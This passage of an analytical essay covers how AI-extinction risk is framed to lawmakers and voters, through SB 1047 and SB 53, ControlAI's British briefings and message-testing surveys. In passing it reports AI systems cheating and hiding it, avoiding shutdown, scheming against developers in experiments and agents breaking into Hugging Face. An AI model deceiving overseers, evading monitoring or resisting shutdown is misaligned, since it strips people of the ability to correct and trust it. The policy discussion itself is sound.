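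None of the three poll questions mentioned extinction or losing control of AI, so the polls can't show whether that argument would have won or lost support. They do show that a supporter who writes the description of the bill can win a large majority without that argument. The sponsors had reason to think their framing worked on voters. But voters did not decide whether the bill became law, and the governor and the companies lobbying him would not have relied on a pollster's summary.

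### Soares's case against substituted concerns

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), advised the people drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he recalls that a friend who helped write the bill took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong. The friend thought the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been watered down a little more, while Soares thought watering it down was the problem. He admits that the veto can't settle their disagreement, since both could fit it to what they already believed.

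Speakers replace extinction with another concern, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, because they expect it to go over better, but Soares says it often doesn't. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that his worries were much bigger. He feared that AI would improve itself and wipe everyone "completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

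This story involves only one anonymous official at one dinner, and people have told Soares that politicians say what they think their supporters want to hear. That explanation fits only partly, because the guests had talked about Iran. Still, an official who knew Soares was at the table might have guessed what he hoped to hear. The other guests told Soares afterward that they were surprised, and he says they have spoken more openly since. He also cites unexpectedly warm advance praise for the book he wrote with Yudkowsky.

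Substituting a concern also uses up attention, because a legislator who spends an hour hearing about biological weapons hears nothing in that hour about losing control of AI. Soares adds that if the same visitor returns a year later to say that AI is on track to kill everyone, the legislator may reasonably wonder why the visitor didn't mention it the first time. This seems right whether or not the official at the dinner was typical, because it depends only on the legislator remembering the earlier meeting.

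Soares also thinks the milder message confuses people. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance saying that it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. He argues that both men thought the debate was about an ordinary young industry. If the danger is that everyone dies, neither reply addresses it. Both quotations are about AI regulation in general, so they are weak evidence about this bill's effect. Newsom's complaint about the size threshold is a better example of the confusion.

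Another claim is that arguing from substitute concerns instead of extinction can turn possible allies into opponents. A conservative who dislikes business regulation might still support stopping a technology that could kill his constituents, but a bill about reports and audits offers him only regulation. Soares finds some hope in Vance, who later read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed a commitment to a race, while Soares thought Vance was engaging with the real problem for the first time. Vance's answer is compatible with both readings. No one has yet identified a politician who feared extinction and opposed SB 1047 because it was too mild.

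Listeners can sense evasion. Soares says it looks "fishy" when people who say they believe everyone is going to die propose annual reporting requirements. A reader of *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* had raised a related doubt, that safety plans might help officials notice a dangerous model but a company could make the danger sound routine.

However, Soares describes SB 1047 as a bill that "more-or-less required AI companies to file annual safety reports", which leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown capability and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. This simplification is itself misleading and makes the sponsors look more evasive than they were. A modest request is also not suspicious if the speaker admits it is modest. One commenter on Aaronson's post argued that first attempts at regulation are usually bad, but that humanity has to start practicing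 its response to "the threat of AI doom". Someone who says this has not hidden her main concern, and a legislator can still support the small first step.

Together, Soares's claims about confusion and evasion are more convincing than his claim that candor wins votes, because they concern what listeners learn and don't depend on predicting what a legislature will do. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he also suggests that the bill held the Overton window in place by implying that nobody who talked about AI killing everyone would be taken seriously. That is harder to establish, because many groups each have their own window, and the doubts that *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* raises about forecasting such shifts apply here too. Its advice to communicate simply fits Soares's position, but its reasoning counts against blaming one bill for what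 senators in Washington came to think.

### Speaking without shame

Soares also gives advice about manner. If a speaker seems embarrassed to believe that AI could kill everyone, he says, listeners will treat the belief as embarrassing. Many prominent scientists share the concern, so speakers needn't present it as a fringe view. He suspects that people who feel uncomfortable saying something unusual mistake that discomfort for evidence that the audience will react badly. If they have only raised the subject apologetically, they haven't tested how audiences react when they raise it calmly.

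Soares says that by cowardice he means what people leave out, not their tone. Under that definition, a lobbyist who confidently changes the subject to scams is still being cowardly, while one who apologizes nervously but describes extinction accurately is not. His definition of courage allows a visitor to tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, explain what she believes, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap.

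In Soares's examples, saying "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky" is courageous if the speaker believes it. So is an AI developer saying that all AI companies should ideally shut down, but that he is building the technology because he would do it better than the next person. Soares thinks the developer's conduct may be less brave than his words. Agreeing that it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make biological weapons is cowardly only when the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. A biosecurity specialist who worries most about terrorists could say the same thing candidly, so listeners can't tell from the wording alone whether a speaker has substituted one concern for another.

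One reader accepted the advice about shame but not Soares's view that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. This reader still thinks the threat is real and that society should do more about it, and suggested that people plainly state whatever position they are confident in. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may feel stupid, or decide that the speaker is an ideologue, and not voice the real objection. Shlegeris prefers to indicate which claims are easier to accept. For example, it is easier to believe that AI will be hugely important than that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares agreed that nobody should pretend or condescend, so little disagreement remained about how to speak to listeners.

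### The replies about strategy

Shlegeris and Soares disagreed much more about SB 1047. Shlegeris thought a more restrictive bill would have been less likely to pass, because opponents could have attacked it more easily and fewer people would have considered it a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, and said it surely wouldn't have been the AI companies and investors who had lobbied against it. He also thought the bill as written would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

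Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill that addressed the extinction threat directly, not the same bill with a few more restrictions. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he warned that he might be misremembering in his own favor.

He added that, since Newsom vetoed the real bill, a different one arguably had a better chance. That is true only in hindsight. Suppose the drafters in early 2024 gave the milder bill a 50% chance of becoming law and the franker one 20%. After the veto, the milder bill's chance is zero, so 20% looks better, but the drafters had to choose before they knew the outcome. To choose the franker bill, they would have needed to value the conversation, or the franker law itself, enough to accept a chance of passage 30 percentage points lower. Soares plausibly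 did, because he thought the milder law would have done little to prevent extinction. Shlegeris thought it would have helped, so he had much more to lose by choosing the franker bill.

They also disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive by 2025. Shlegeris gave nearly all the credit to improvements in AI, which would mean that candor worked because of its timing. Soares thought this was part of the explanation, but pointed out that congressional staff had received him well in the summer of 2023 and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before some of the advances that impressed people most. He also credited stories of AI systems that cheat and hide it or avoid being switched off, and the people who had spent two years explaining the danger bluntly. His dates don't separate these causes very well, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI famous by the summer of 2023. His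 friend from the drafting team conceded that the praise for the book was "slightly breaking" the friend's picture of what people could say in public, but added that success in 2025 didn't show that the same approach would have worked for SB 1047.

Soares had said that people who waver between a 25% and a 90% chance of catastrophe should set the number aside and say what they are sure of, which is that the situation "is ridiculous and should stop". Another participant objected that someone at 25% can't honestly say this without specifying how it would stop, because many ways of stopping could make things worse. The participant compared such a person to leftists in Iran who confidently argued that the Shah's regime should end, and were in some sense right, but had not considered what might replace it.

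A badly designed halt can add at most 10 percentage points to a 90% chance of catastrophe, but it could add as much as 75 to a 25% chance. Someone who puts the chance at 25% therefore has far more to lose from a vague call to stop, and would mislead her audience if she sounded as sure of the remedy as someone who puts it at 90%.

Another reader pointed out an error in the opposite direction. Many people privately wish that AI development would stop but worry about it being stopped in a harmful way, and in public they say only that they prefer to continue with safeguards. The participant who had raised the objection admitted to sometimes doing this, and resolved to say more often that "obviously I wish people just wouldn't do this". Someone who puts the risk at 25% can say that as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%, and can also warn about bad ways to stop.

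### Loss of control enters the law

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. Wiener asked for much less than he had in 2024. SB 53 does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

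SB 53 refers to loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047 did. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including through a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The incidents that companies must report include "loss of control of a frontier model" that causes death or injury and, in some circumstances, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. The nearest equivalent in SB 1047 was a definition that relied on criminal law.

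Comparing the two bills helps separate the effects of duties and language, which Soares and Shlegeris had argued about together. SB 1047 seems to have lost support because of its stronger duties, as Shlegeris said, since the law that passed had weaker ones. But SB 53 passed even though it named loss of control, so at least part of the caution about language in 2024 may have been unnecessary. The comparison is far from controlled. By 2025 researchers had published examples of AI systems deceiving people in tests, Newsom had commissioned an expert report on frontier AI, and companies had less reason to fight SB 53 because it required little of them. Soares could also reply that SB 53 makes the mismatch worse, because it names an AI escaping control and then requires its developer to publish a plan.

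Other legislators have moved in the same direction, unevenly. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, whose definition of safety incidents included a model acting without a user's request. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on changes to bring it closer to California's law. In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have since backed an AI Kill Switch Act, a blunter name for what SB 1047 called a "full shutdown". The state sponsors who called for pacing in September 2026 warned of "a catastrophe", which could refer to extinction or to a severe cyberattack.

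Legislators now write loss of control into law, but SB 53's definitions still don't mention extinction. The law covers it in principle, since an event that kills everyone would exceed the threshold of 50 deaths. But a lawmaker reading that threshold is more likely to think of an industrial accident, and can vote for the law without deciding whether the danger of extinction is real.

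## ControlAI's move from deepfakes to extinction in Britain

The sponsors of SB 1047 left extinction out of their case for the bill, so nobody knows how California's legislators would have responded to it. In Britain, the nonprofit ControlAI first campaigned against deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made images, videos or voices of real people who did not consent to them. It then began telling lawmakers that AI could kill everyone. Some lawmakers supported both campaigns.

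### Is asking for less a lie?

The argument for the second approach predates both campaigns. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) describe people who think progress toward AGI should stop, decide that this is politically impossible, and publicly support something milder while taking care to say nothing false. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because these people hide their beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others.

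Their newest example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Many people in AI safety endorsed such policies much more loudly than they said development should stop. Amodei then used his company's policy to present a moratorium as extreme, and people told Leahy and Alfour that they spoke for a small minority.

This kind of concealment also harms the people who speak openly. Suppose ten advisers visit a minister, and eight of them privately want a halt. If only two say so, the minister will think those two are eccentric, and they lose credibility because the other six hid their view.

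The most popular reply came from a reader named Daniel, who agreed that hiding one's beliefs this way is misleading but objected to calling it lying. He also argued that asking for a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as he doesn't misrepresent his preference elsewhere. Another reader thought Daniel was quibbling about style to avoid the main point.

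Saul's definition of lying supports Daniel's view of what counts as lying. But she also thinks that misleading someone is usually no better, so showing that someone didn't lie doesn't clear them of wrongdoing. The minimum wage example works because voters expect campaigners to ask for what they can get, so few would infer from a call for $15 that the campaigner opposes $20. A minister who has never heard of extinction risk can't make that allowance, so if an adviser asks her for annual safety reports, she will assume that they would satisfy him.

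He can correct this by telling her that he would rather stop development but thinks the reports are still worth having. That way he asks for less than he wants without hiding anything. If he says nothing and expects her to draw the wrong conclusion, he fails the Bayesian honesty test. If she asks whether reports are enough and he says yes, he lies. Leahy and Alfour are right that his silence can mislead her as badly as the lie would, but their definition of lying is too broad. It would include a dinner guest who keeps quiet about politics, knowing that the others will take this as agreement.

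### The campaign against deepfakes

ControlAI's campaign against deepfakes began in December 2023, soon after that essay appeared, and ended in June 2024. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 legislators from Westminster and the devolved parliaments endorsed the campaign's goal of a ban.

*Combatting deepfakes* (Miotti and Wasil, 2024), the campaign's report, proposed making it a crime to create or spread deepfakes. It also proposed that companies that develop AI models, offer them to users or rent out computing power should be liable if they don't take reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. Andrea Miotti founded and runs ControlAI.

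Two years later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, attacked this campaign in the discussion of Alfour's essay *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026). Habryka said the campaign page exaggerated the harm, cherry-picked its statistics and offered "vibes" instead of arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith, because he doubted its staff thought deepfakes were very bad and suspected they mainly wanted to slow AI down. He thought that if AI posed no extinction risk, the drawbacks of regulating it heavily to stop deepfakes would far outweigh the benefits.

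Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He quoted the page's claims that deepfakes can steal a person's face and voice, and that anyone can make one from a single photo or a ten-second recording. He restated these as arguments that deepfakes make fraud easier, that people use them to make pornography of others without consent, and that they will soon be everywhere. He added that a campaign page is only an introduction and that the full case was in the report. He asked Habryka which passages overstated the problem and by how much, and complained that Habryka had never sent his case against regulation.

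The report's main argument is that billions of people can make deepfakes but only a few companies supply the technology, and nobody can withdraw software that people have already downloaded. Habryka is therefore wrong that the campaign offered no arguments.

His complaint about statistics is stronger. The report and ControlAI's policy page say that deepfake fraud increased by 3,000% between 2022 and 2023 and that sexual deepfakes increased by over 400%. Neither gives the starting numbers, so the 3,000% increase could be a rise from 10 cases to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. The fraud figure comes from Onfido, a company that sells identity checks. The Future of Life Institute repeated both figures in *Combatting Deepfakes*, also without the starting numbers.

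The policy page also says that no laws effectively target the creation and circulation of deepfakes. Miotti and Wasil describe a 2023 British law that bans sharing intimate deepfakes without consent and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue. Even ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* on deepfakes says that current legislation slows the sharing of such images. The word "effectively" makes the policy page's claim defensible, but many readers would conclude that Britain had no deepfake law at all.

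Habryka's charge about motives is harder to test. In his essay, Alfour says that ControlAI took on short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise" and turned to superintelligence once it had raised the money. This suggests that deepfakes were never the organization's main concern, though its staff may still have wanted to stop them. But liability for model developers and computing companies would also help someone who wanted to restrain advanced AI, and the report's executive summary doesn't mention that use.

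The campaign is at least awkward by the standard Alfour had helped set in 2023. ControlAI had campaigned publicly about extinction around the British summit on AI safety, so an MP who looked up the group could have learned what else it wanted. But the statement to MPs described most AI-generated media as "beneficial and innocuous", and an MP who read only the statement would have had no reason to look further.

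### How the briefings work

In the autumn of 2024, ControlAI began asking lawmakers to support a statement about superintelligence. García Martínez, who leads this work, describes her method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She emails lawmakers she has never met, writes again if they don't answer, and asks those she meets to introduce her to colleagues. Most of the lawmakers she met had used a chatbot for small tasks but knew little else about AI. One aide told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

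A briefing takes about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens with the 2023 statement on extinction and its signatories. If she began by saying that AI could cause extinction, listeners would ask how, and she has no authority of her own. By the time she explains the danger, they want to know what worried the signatories. She says that engineers grow AI systems instead of building them line by line, so even experts barely understand how they work. She then describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and compares AI to bridges, drugs and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before anyone uses them.

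She has also learned to bring out assumptions that lawmakers don't state. One told her that if a company were building something too dangerous, its board would stop it. Another interrupted to ask what he could do, since he could "go home very aware" and still not know what to do, so she now mentions possible next steps earlier.

The first of these steps is signing a four-sentence statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It also says that specialized AI is beneficial but superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Supporters can then speak publicly, question ministers, call debates or propose amendments.

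Staffers and MPs who saw a draft warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. She kept the word because leading experts had used it to describe the risk, and more than 100 lawmakers signed.

The warning was wrong, but the statement's wording did make signing easier. "Extinction" appears only in a sentence about what other people have said, so a lawmaker can sign without claiming to believe it. The statement also asks for regulation, so lawmakers who signed in early 2025 had not asked for the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants. García Martínez says she discussed the ban more directly as lawmakers came to understand the problem.

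ControlAI has been less careful with the experts' words elsewhere. The 2023 statement called the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI's home page in 2026, *Superintelligent AI*, says that top experts call AI "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". This is a misleading simplification, because two dangers can both be priorities without being equally likely or equally bad.

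### Counting the results

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 lawmakers briefed, about a third of whom signed |
| December 2025 | More than 100 supporters |
| January 2026 | Two House of Lords debates, one of them on an international moratorium |
| February 2026 | Over 150 lawmakers briefed, 112 supporters |
| March 2026 | A Commons amendment on emergency shutdown of AI systems and data centers |
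| May 2026 | 125 supporters, 93 of them in Westminster |
| September 2026 | A bill to ban superintelligence, and a letter from over 70 MPs and peers backing it |

The number of supporters seems to have grown more slowly after May. Fortune (2026) gave the total at the end of July as "more than 125".

In his essay, Alfour treats the February figures as proof that the experts were wrong to tell ControlAI to stick to current issues. He thinks persuading lawmakers is the easiest part of the work, because they already care about staying alive. The hard parts, in his view, are getting their attention, informing them and finding something useful for them to do.

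A commenter named David was less impressed. He counted about 35 MPs among the 112 supporters, out of 650 in the House of Commons. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in devolved parliaments. He looked up what five of the MPs had said about AI. One of them, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualized images and the climate impact of data centers. He also found that 33 MPs had signed an ordinary motion about the dangers of chatbots, especially to children.

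Five MPs are too few to show much, because the true share who had spoken up could be anywhere from close to zero to seven in ten. Later figures suggest that David was roughly right. ControlAI's allies counted 20 public statements on extinction risk from the briefings by May 2026. If each came from a different supporter, 16% of the 125 had made one.

The motion on chatbots supports Alfour more than David allowed. It concerned children, sexual content and self-harm, which are near-term harms that experts consider easy to raise. If about as many MPs will sign a statement that mentions extinction, the word can't be as off-putting as the experts had warned, although ControlAI needed more than a year of briefings to get those signatures. David's comparison is better evidence against the claim that these signatures show deep commitment.

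Another reader divided political actions into fake ones, such as signing a vague statement, and real ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Giving lawmakers information may be enough to get a signature, but they have to accept the worldview behind a law to pass it. Alfour replied that he wanted a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. That is a reasonable plan, but it means the signatures are evidence of success only if the harder steps follow.

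### An assessment by allies

lgonza and a co-writer wrote the most detailed assessment of the campaign. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft before publication. The writers disclose this and invite criticism, but the assessment isn't independent.

They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns on subjects such as climate, Palestine and the European Union. ControlAI had recruited about 94 lawmakers a year, or 31 for each of the three staff members working on British lawmakers. They call it one of the fastest and most efficient campaigns they found, and recommend that people worried about extinction give it more money.

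The ranking depends on which politicians are included. A quarter of ControlAI's supporters sit in devolved parliaments, and about half of the rest are in the House of Lords. Dividing the assessment's totals for MPs alone by the length of each campaign gives a different result.

| Campaign | All supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 45 | 35 |
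| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 118 | 118 |

ControlAI's rate of recruiting MPs matches Zero Hour's but is well below the other campaigns'. It also may not be more efficient, because Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament and so recruited between 22 and 45 lawmakers per person each year, a range that includes ControlAI's 31. Even so, matching established climate campaigns on such an unfamiliar subject is a good result.

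The assessment also says that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts, which is hard to reconcile with the 64 legislators who had endorsed its deepfakes campaign a few months earlier. At least six of them later backed its work on superintelligence: the MPs Ben Lake, Alex Sobel and John McDonnell, and the peers Lord Browne, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron. The July 2024 election removed many of the others from the Commons. These six may have signed both statements because they already cared about technology, and the deepfakes campaign may not have helped at all, but they did know of ControlAI beforehand.

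According to the assessment, about 48.5% of the lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, about 160 meetings would produce at most 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 seem to have signed by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez says that after the first 40 or 50 supporters, the campaign started to spread from colleague to colleague. She had hoped for this, but a lawmaker who signs because a colleague did may know little about extinction risk.

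The writers admit that signatures are not policy, that some lawmakers might have reached the same views anyway, and that they can't separate the method's effect from the skill of the people using it. They don't add that they can't tell how a milder message would have done, but the deepfakes campaign gives a rough idea. It gained the support of 64 legislators in at most seven months, or about 110 a year, slightly faster than the extinction campaign. So naming extinction seems to have lost ControlAI little support, but there is no sign that it attracted more than deepfakes had.

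### From signatures to a bill

By the autumn of 2026, some supporters had done more than sign. Sobel had put forward the March amendment, which would let a minister order AI systems or data centers to shut down in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" in the House of Lords. In September, Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence.

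Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill, which defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This definition describes loss of control far more directly than SB 1047 did. It also presents the problem as a threat to national security, a concern that members of any party can support whether or not they expect human extinction.

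ControlAI publicly warns of extinction and openly asks for what it wants, a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects the "pacing" that company heads had proposed, because slowing down on the way to superintelligence would not remove the threat. He also says he does not oppose AI in general, which he considers vital for defense and science. This caveat addresses Rob Miles's worry about "Pause AI" and limits what ControlAI asks lawmakers to give up.

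The government has rejected both the ban and the kill switch. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill, his government answered that it was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to raise awareness. ControlAI has moved some lawmakers from adding their signatures to drafting and proposing laws, but none of those laws has passed.

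The timing also makes it hard to know how much credit the briefings deserve. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, which gave any MP who read the news a new reason to worry. García Martínez had already written in February that visible harms and rapid progress were helping her. Her example was deepfakes, which she said had been marginal in 2023. ControlAI was calling them a growing threat to society that year, which gives Habryka some support but also suggests that the campaign was right about the threat growing.

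### Officials who have never heard the argument

A policy adviser who briefs officials across Europe thinks the dispute over framing is secondary. He estimates that about 2% of the policymakers he deals with have heard enough about the danger to hold an opinion, and another 10% have heard something, mostly from people who dismiss it. The remaining 88%, including some in important AI governance jobs, have never discussed it. He concludes that the field mainly needs more people giving briefings.

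These are one person's impressions, but they fit what García Martínez found in Britain. They also suggest that her results may have another explanation: ControlAI greatly increased its number of meetings as well as changing its message, so lawmakers may have responded to someone taking the time to explain the subject at all. Its experience supports telling officials about extinction, but doesn't show that briefing them on narrower topics is ineffective.

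Alfour's essay goes much further, accusing the AI safety community of habitually finding respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction. He calls this habit the "Spectre." The alternatives he lists include technical research, jobs at AI companies and policy work that leaves out extinction, and he names government AI safety institutes and organizations that test models as central examples. David objected that a few dozen MPs' signatures can't justify such an accusation. He also pointed out that Lake's speech had relied on experiments by Apollo Research, one of the testing organizations Alfour criticized.

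Alfour's reply was partly moral. He thinks that people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy should make that belief abundantly clear, whatever the effect on their influence. That argument doesn't depend on how many MPs are persuaded, but it applies only to people who hold the belief, and not to someone who tests models because she is unsure how dangerous they are.

In late November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that he would make controlling it the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20. According to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he said AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, but he cited Britain's AI Security Institute as his authority. Alfour had criticized the institute for publishing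 a report on AI trends that didn't mention extinction.

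## Leading with jobs, children and other near harms

ControlAI's briefings take 45 minutes, far more time than most voters will give to AI. An early proposal on an online effective altruism forum was to start such people with something easier to believe than the "paperclip maximizer", which advocates often used to illustrate the danger. This is an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Advocates would instead begin with milder cases, in which an AI does what someone asked but in a harmful way, and only then mention how bad it could get. General audiences might never need to hear the extreme case, because whatever prevents the mild failures would prevent that one too.

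One reader said this was untrue, because mild failures have easy fixes that do almost nothing to prevent extinction. If a recommender system starts to go wrong, the company can go back to showing posts in date order. Governments can ban autonomous weapons, and companies can use simpler software whose rules people can check. Someone who has heard only about mild failures will sensibly prefer these fixes. Another reader objected that a speaker who talks mainly about recommender systems is leaving out evidence of how frightened many of her colleagues are.

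A defender of the proposal suggested saying that AI might be hard to control, so some experts think it could be really dangerous. The first critic replied that "really dangerous" also describes a chess robot that mistakes a child's finger for a piece. The defender accepted this objection, because a listener who learns why control is hard has at least learned part of the argument. By the end, they mostly agreed that speakers should make their reasoning easy to follow, which is better advice than trying to sound less weird.

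The argument for extinction risk depends on AI being difficult to control, but mostly not on political polarization. In the discussion of *AI safety doesn't have to be weird*, one advocate describes a pitch that includes the difficulty of control. He tells people that companies are spending billions to make AI more capable and that nobody knows how to ensure it respects human values. He leaves out superintelligence because mentioning it makes listeners argue about whether AI will be smarter than they are. He admits that this understates the risk, but a listener who wants to know more is at least thinking about the right problem.

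### Eighteen messages and a forced choice

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for leading with near harms. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies who might act on AI risk and what would move them. They take the risk of extinction seriously and count themselves among the people "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", but they think most of the public will respond differently.

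In October 2025, researchers surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to find out which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random and asked which was most compelling and which was least. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), prevents people from rating everything as important.

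Messages about jobs did best on average. Those about children also did well and varied least from one message to the next. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, while inequality, mental health and extinction did worst, with extinction last. The paper's abstract calls extinction the weakest theme "across all demographics", which is a misleading simplification. In the paper's text, extinction ranks fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

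MaxDiff compares messages only with one another, so a respondent who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 could produce the same scores as one who would never sign anything. The result shows that extinction messages scored lower than jobs messages, but it can't establish the paper's conclusion that extinction messages "fail to mobilize". Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone says an AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme averaged zero, meaning people picked the other two as best about as often as worst.

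Even jobs, the winning theme, might not lead to much action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about extinction performed poorly: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they struggle to engage with anything they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they took these ideas from other fields and have no direct evidence that they apply to AI. The first explanation doesn't fit well with their own findings that internet searches about AI regulation rose only after news coverage of a teenager's suicide, and that messages about weapons of mass destruction outperformed messages about extinction. The lack of a personal connection is a more believable explanation,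 since a parent can easily imagine losing a child.

One piece of their advice fails the Bayesian honesty test. They explain that people judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind, so the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after talking with a chatbot, may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They then recommend such stories for raising public concern "regardless of how common they may be". Raine's death is a good reason to ask what chatbots say to children, and a campaigner can tell the story without misleading anyone if she adds that nobody knows how often this happens.

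### The British trial and its index

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a larger experiment. In its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to vary which harm people read about, then measure both what they said they would do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition. The finished trial, which the lab registered in advance and reported in March 2026, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 British participants.

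According to the lab's own short account in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, AI's environmental effects were the strongest predictor of willingness to act. Job losses ranked much lower, although people mention them most when unprompted, and extinction came last. Anger was more closely associated with willingness to act than fear or anxiety was. A forum summary of the trial gives mobilization index scores of 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

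Neither account gives the formula for the index. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the strongest argument, environmental harm, at 100 and scaled the others to match. The weakest, extinction, scored 14, so zero must represent something lower, perhaps no willingness to act or the level among people who read no argument. If so, extinction had about a seventh of the effect of environmental harm, but the scores don't show how large either effect was or what percentage of people would act. If the environmental argument made an extra 30% of readers willing to act, the extinction argument did so for about 4%. If the first figure was 5%, the second was 0.7%.

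More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence than a stated intention, but the summary doesn't divide the signatures by argument. If the lab split its participants evenly, about 315 people read each argument, and the signing rates of two groups could differ by 7 percentage points by chance. The petition could therefore confirm only a large gap between the environmental harm and extinction arguments.

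Jobs ranked first in the American test but well down the list in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, and the countries and methods also differed. Timing may matter too. The lab noticed more anger about child safety during the week of a scandal over Grok, an AI system that people were using to make sexual images of others. A campaigner who chose topics by such scores would have to keep switching topics.

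The lab also has an interest in the result. ZNetwork's article urges climate funders to support campaigns against data centers and praises the Climate Emergency Fund for doing so. Manifund lists that fund among the lab's donors. The lab registered the trial in advance, which limited its freedom to choose a convenient analysis, but it could still have written a stronger text for one harm than for another.

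The forum summary also compares PauseAI's February 2026 march in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data center in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. But signing a petition is much easier than joining a march, so the numbers don't measure how much more people care about data centers. The residents' win is better evidence, and it gives people elsewhere a reason to try. ZNetwork also cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, while 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant.

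### Longer explanations and the distraction question

The American respondents chose among brief messages, which favors subjects that people already understand. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tried explaining the danger instead. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and about as many said they were more in favor of federal regulation. A story about gradually losing control did best, but the differences between the texts could easily have been due to chance.

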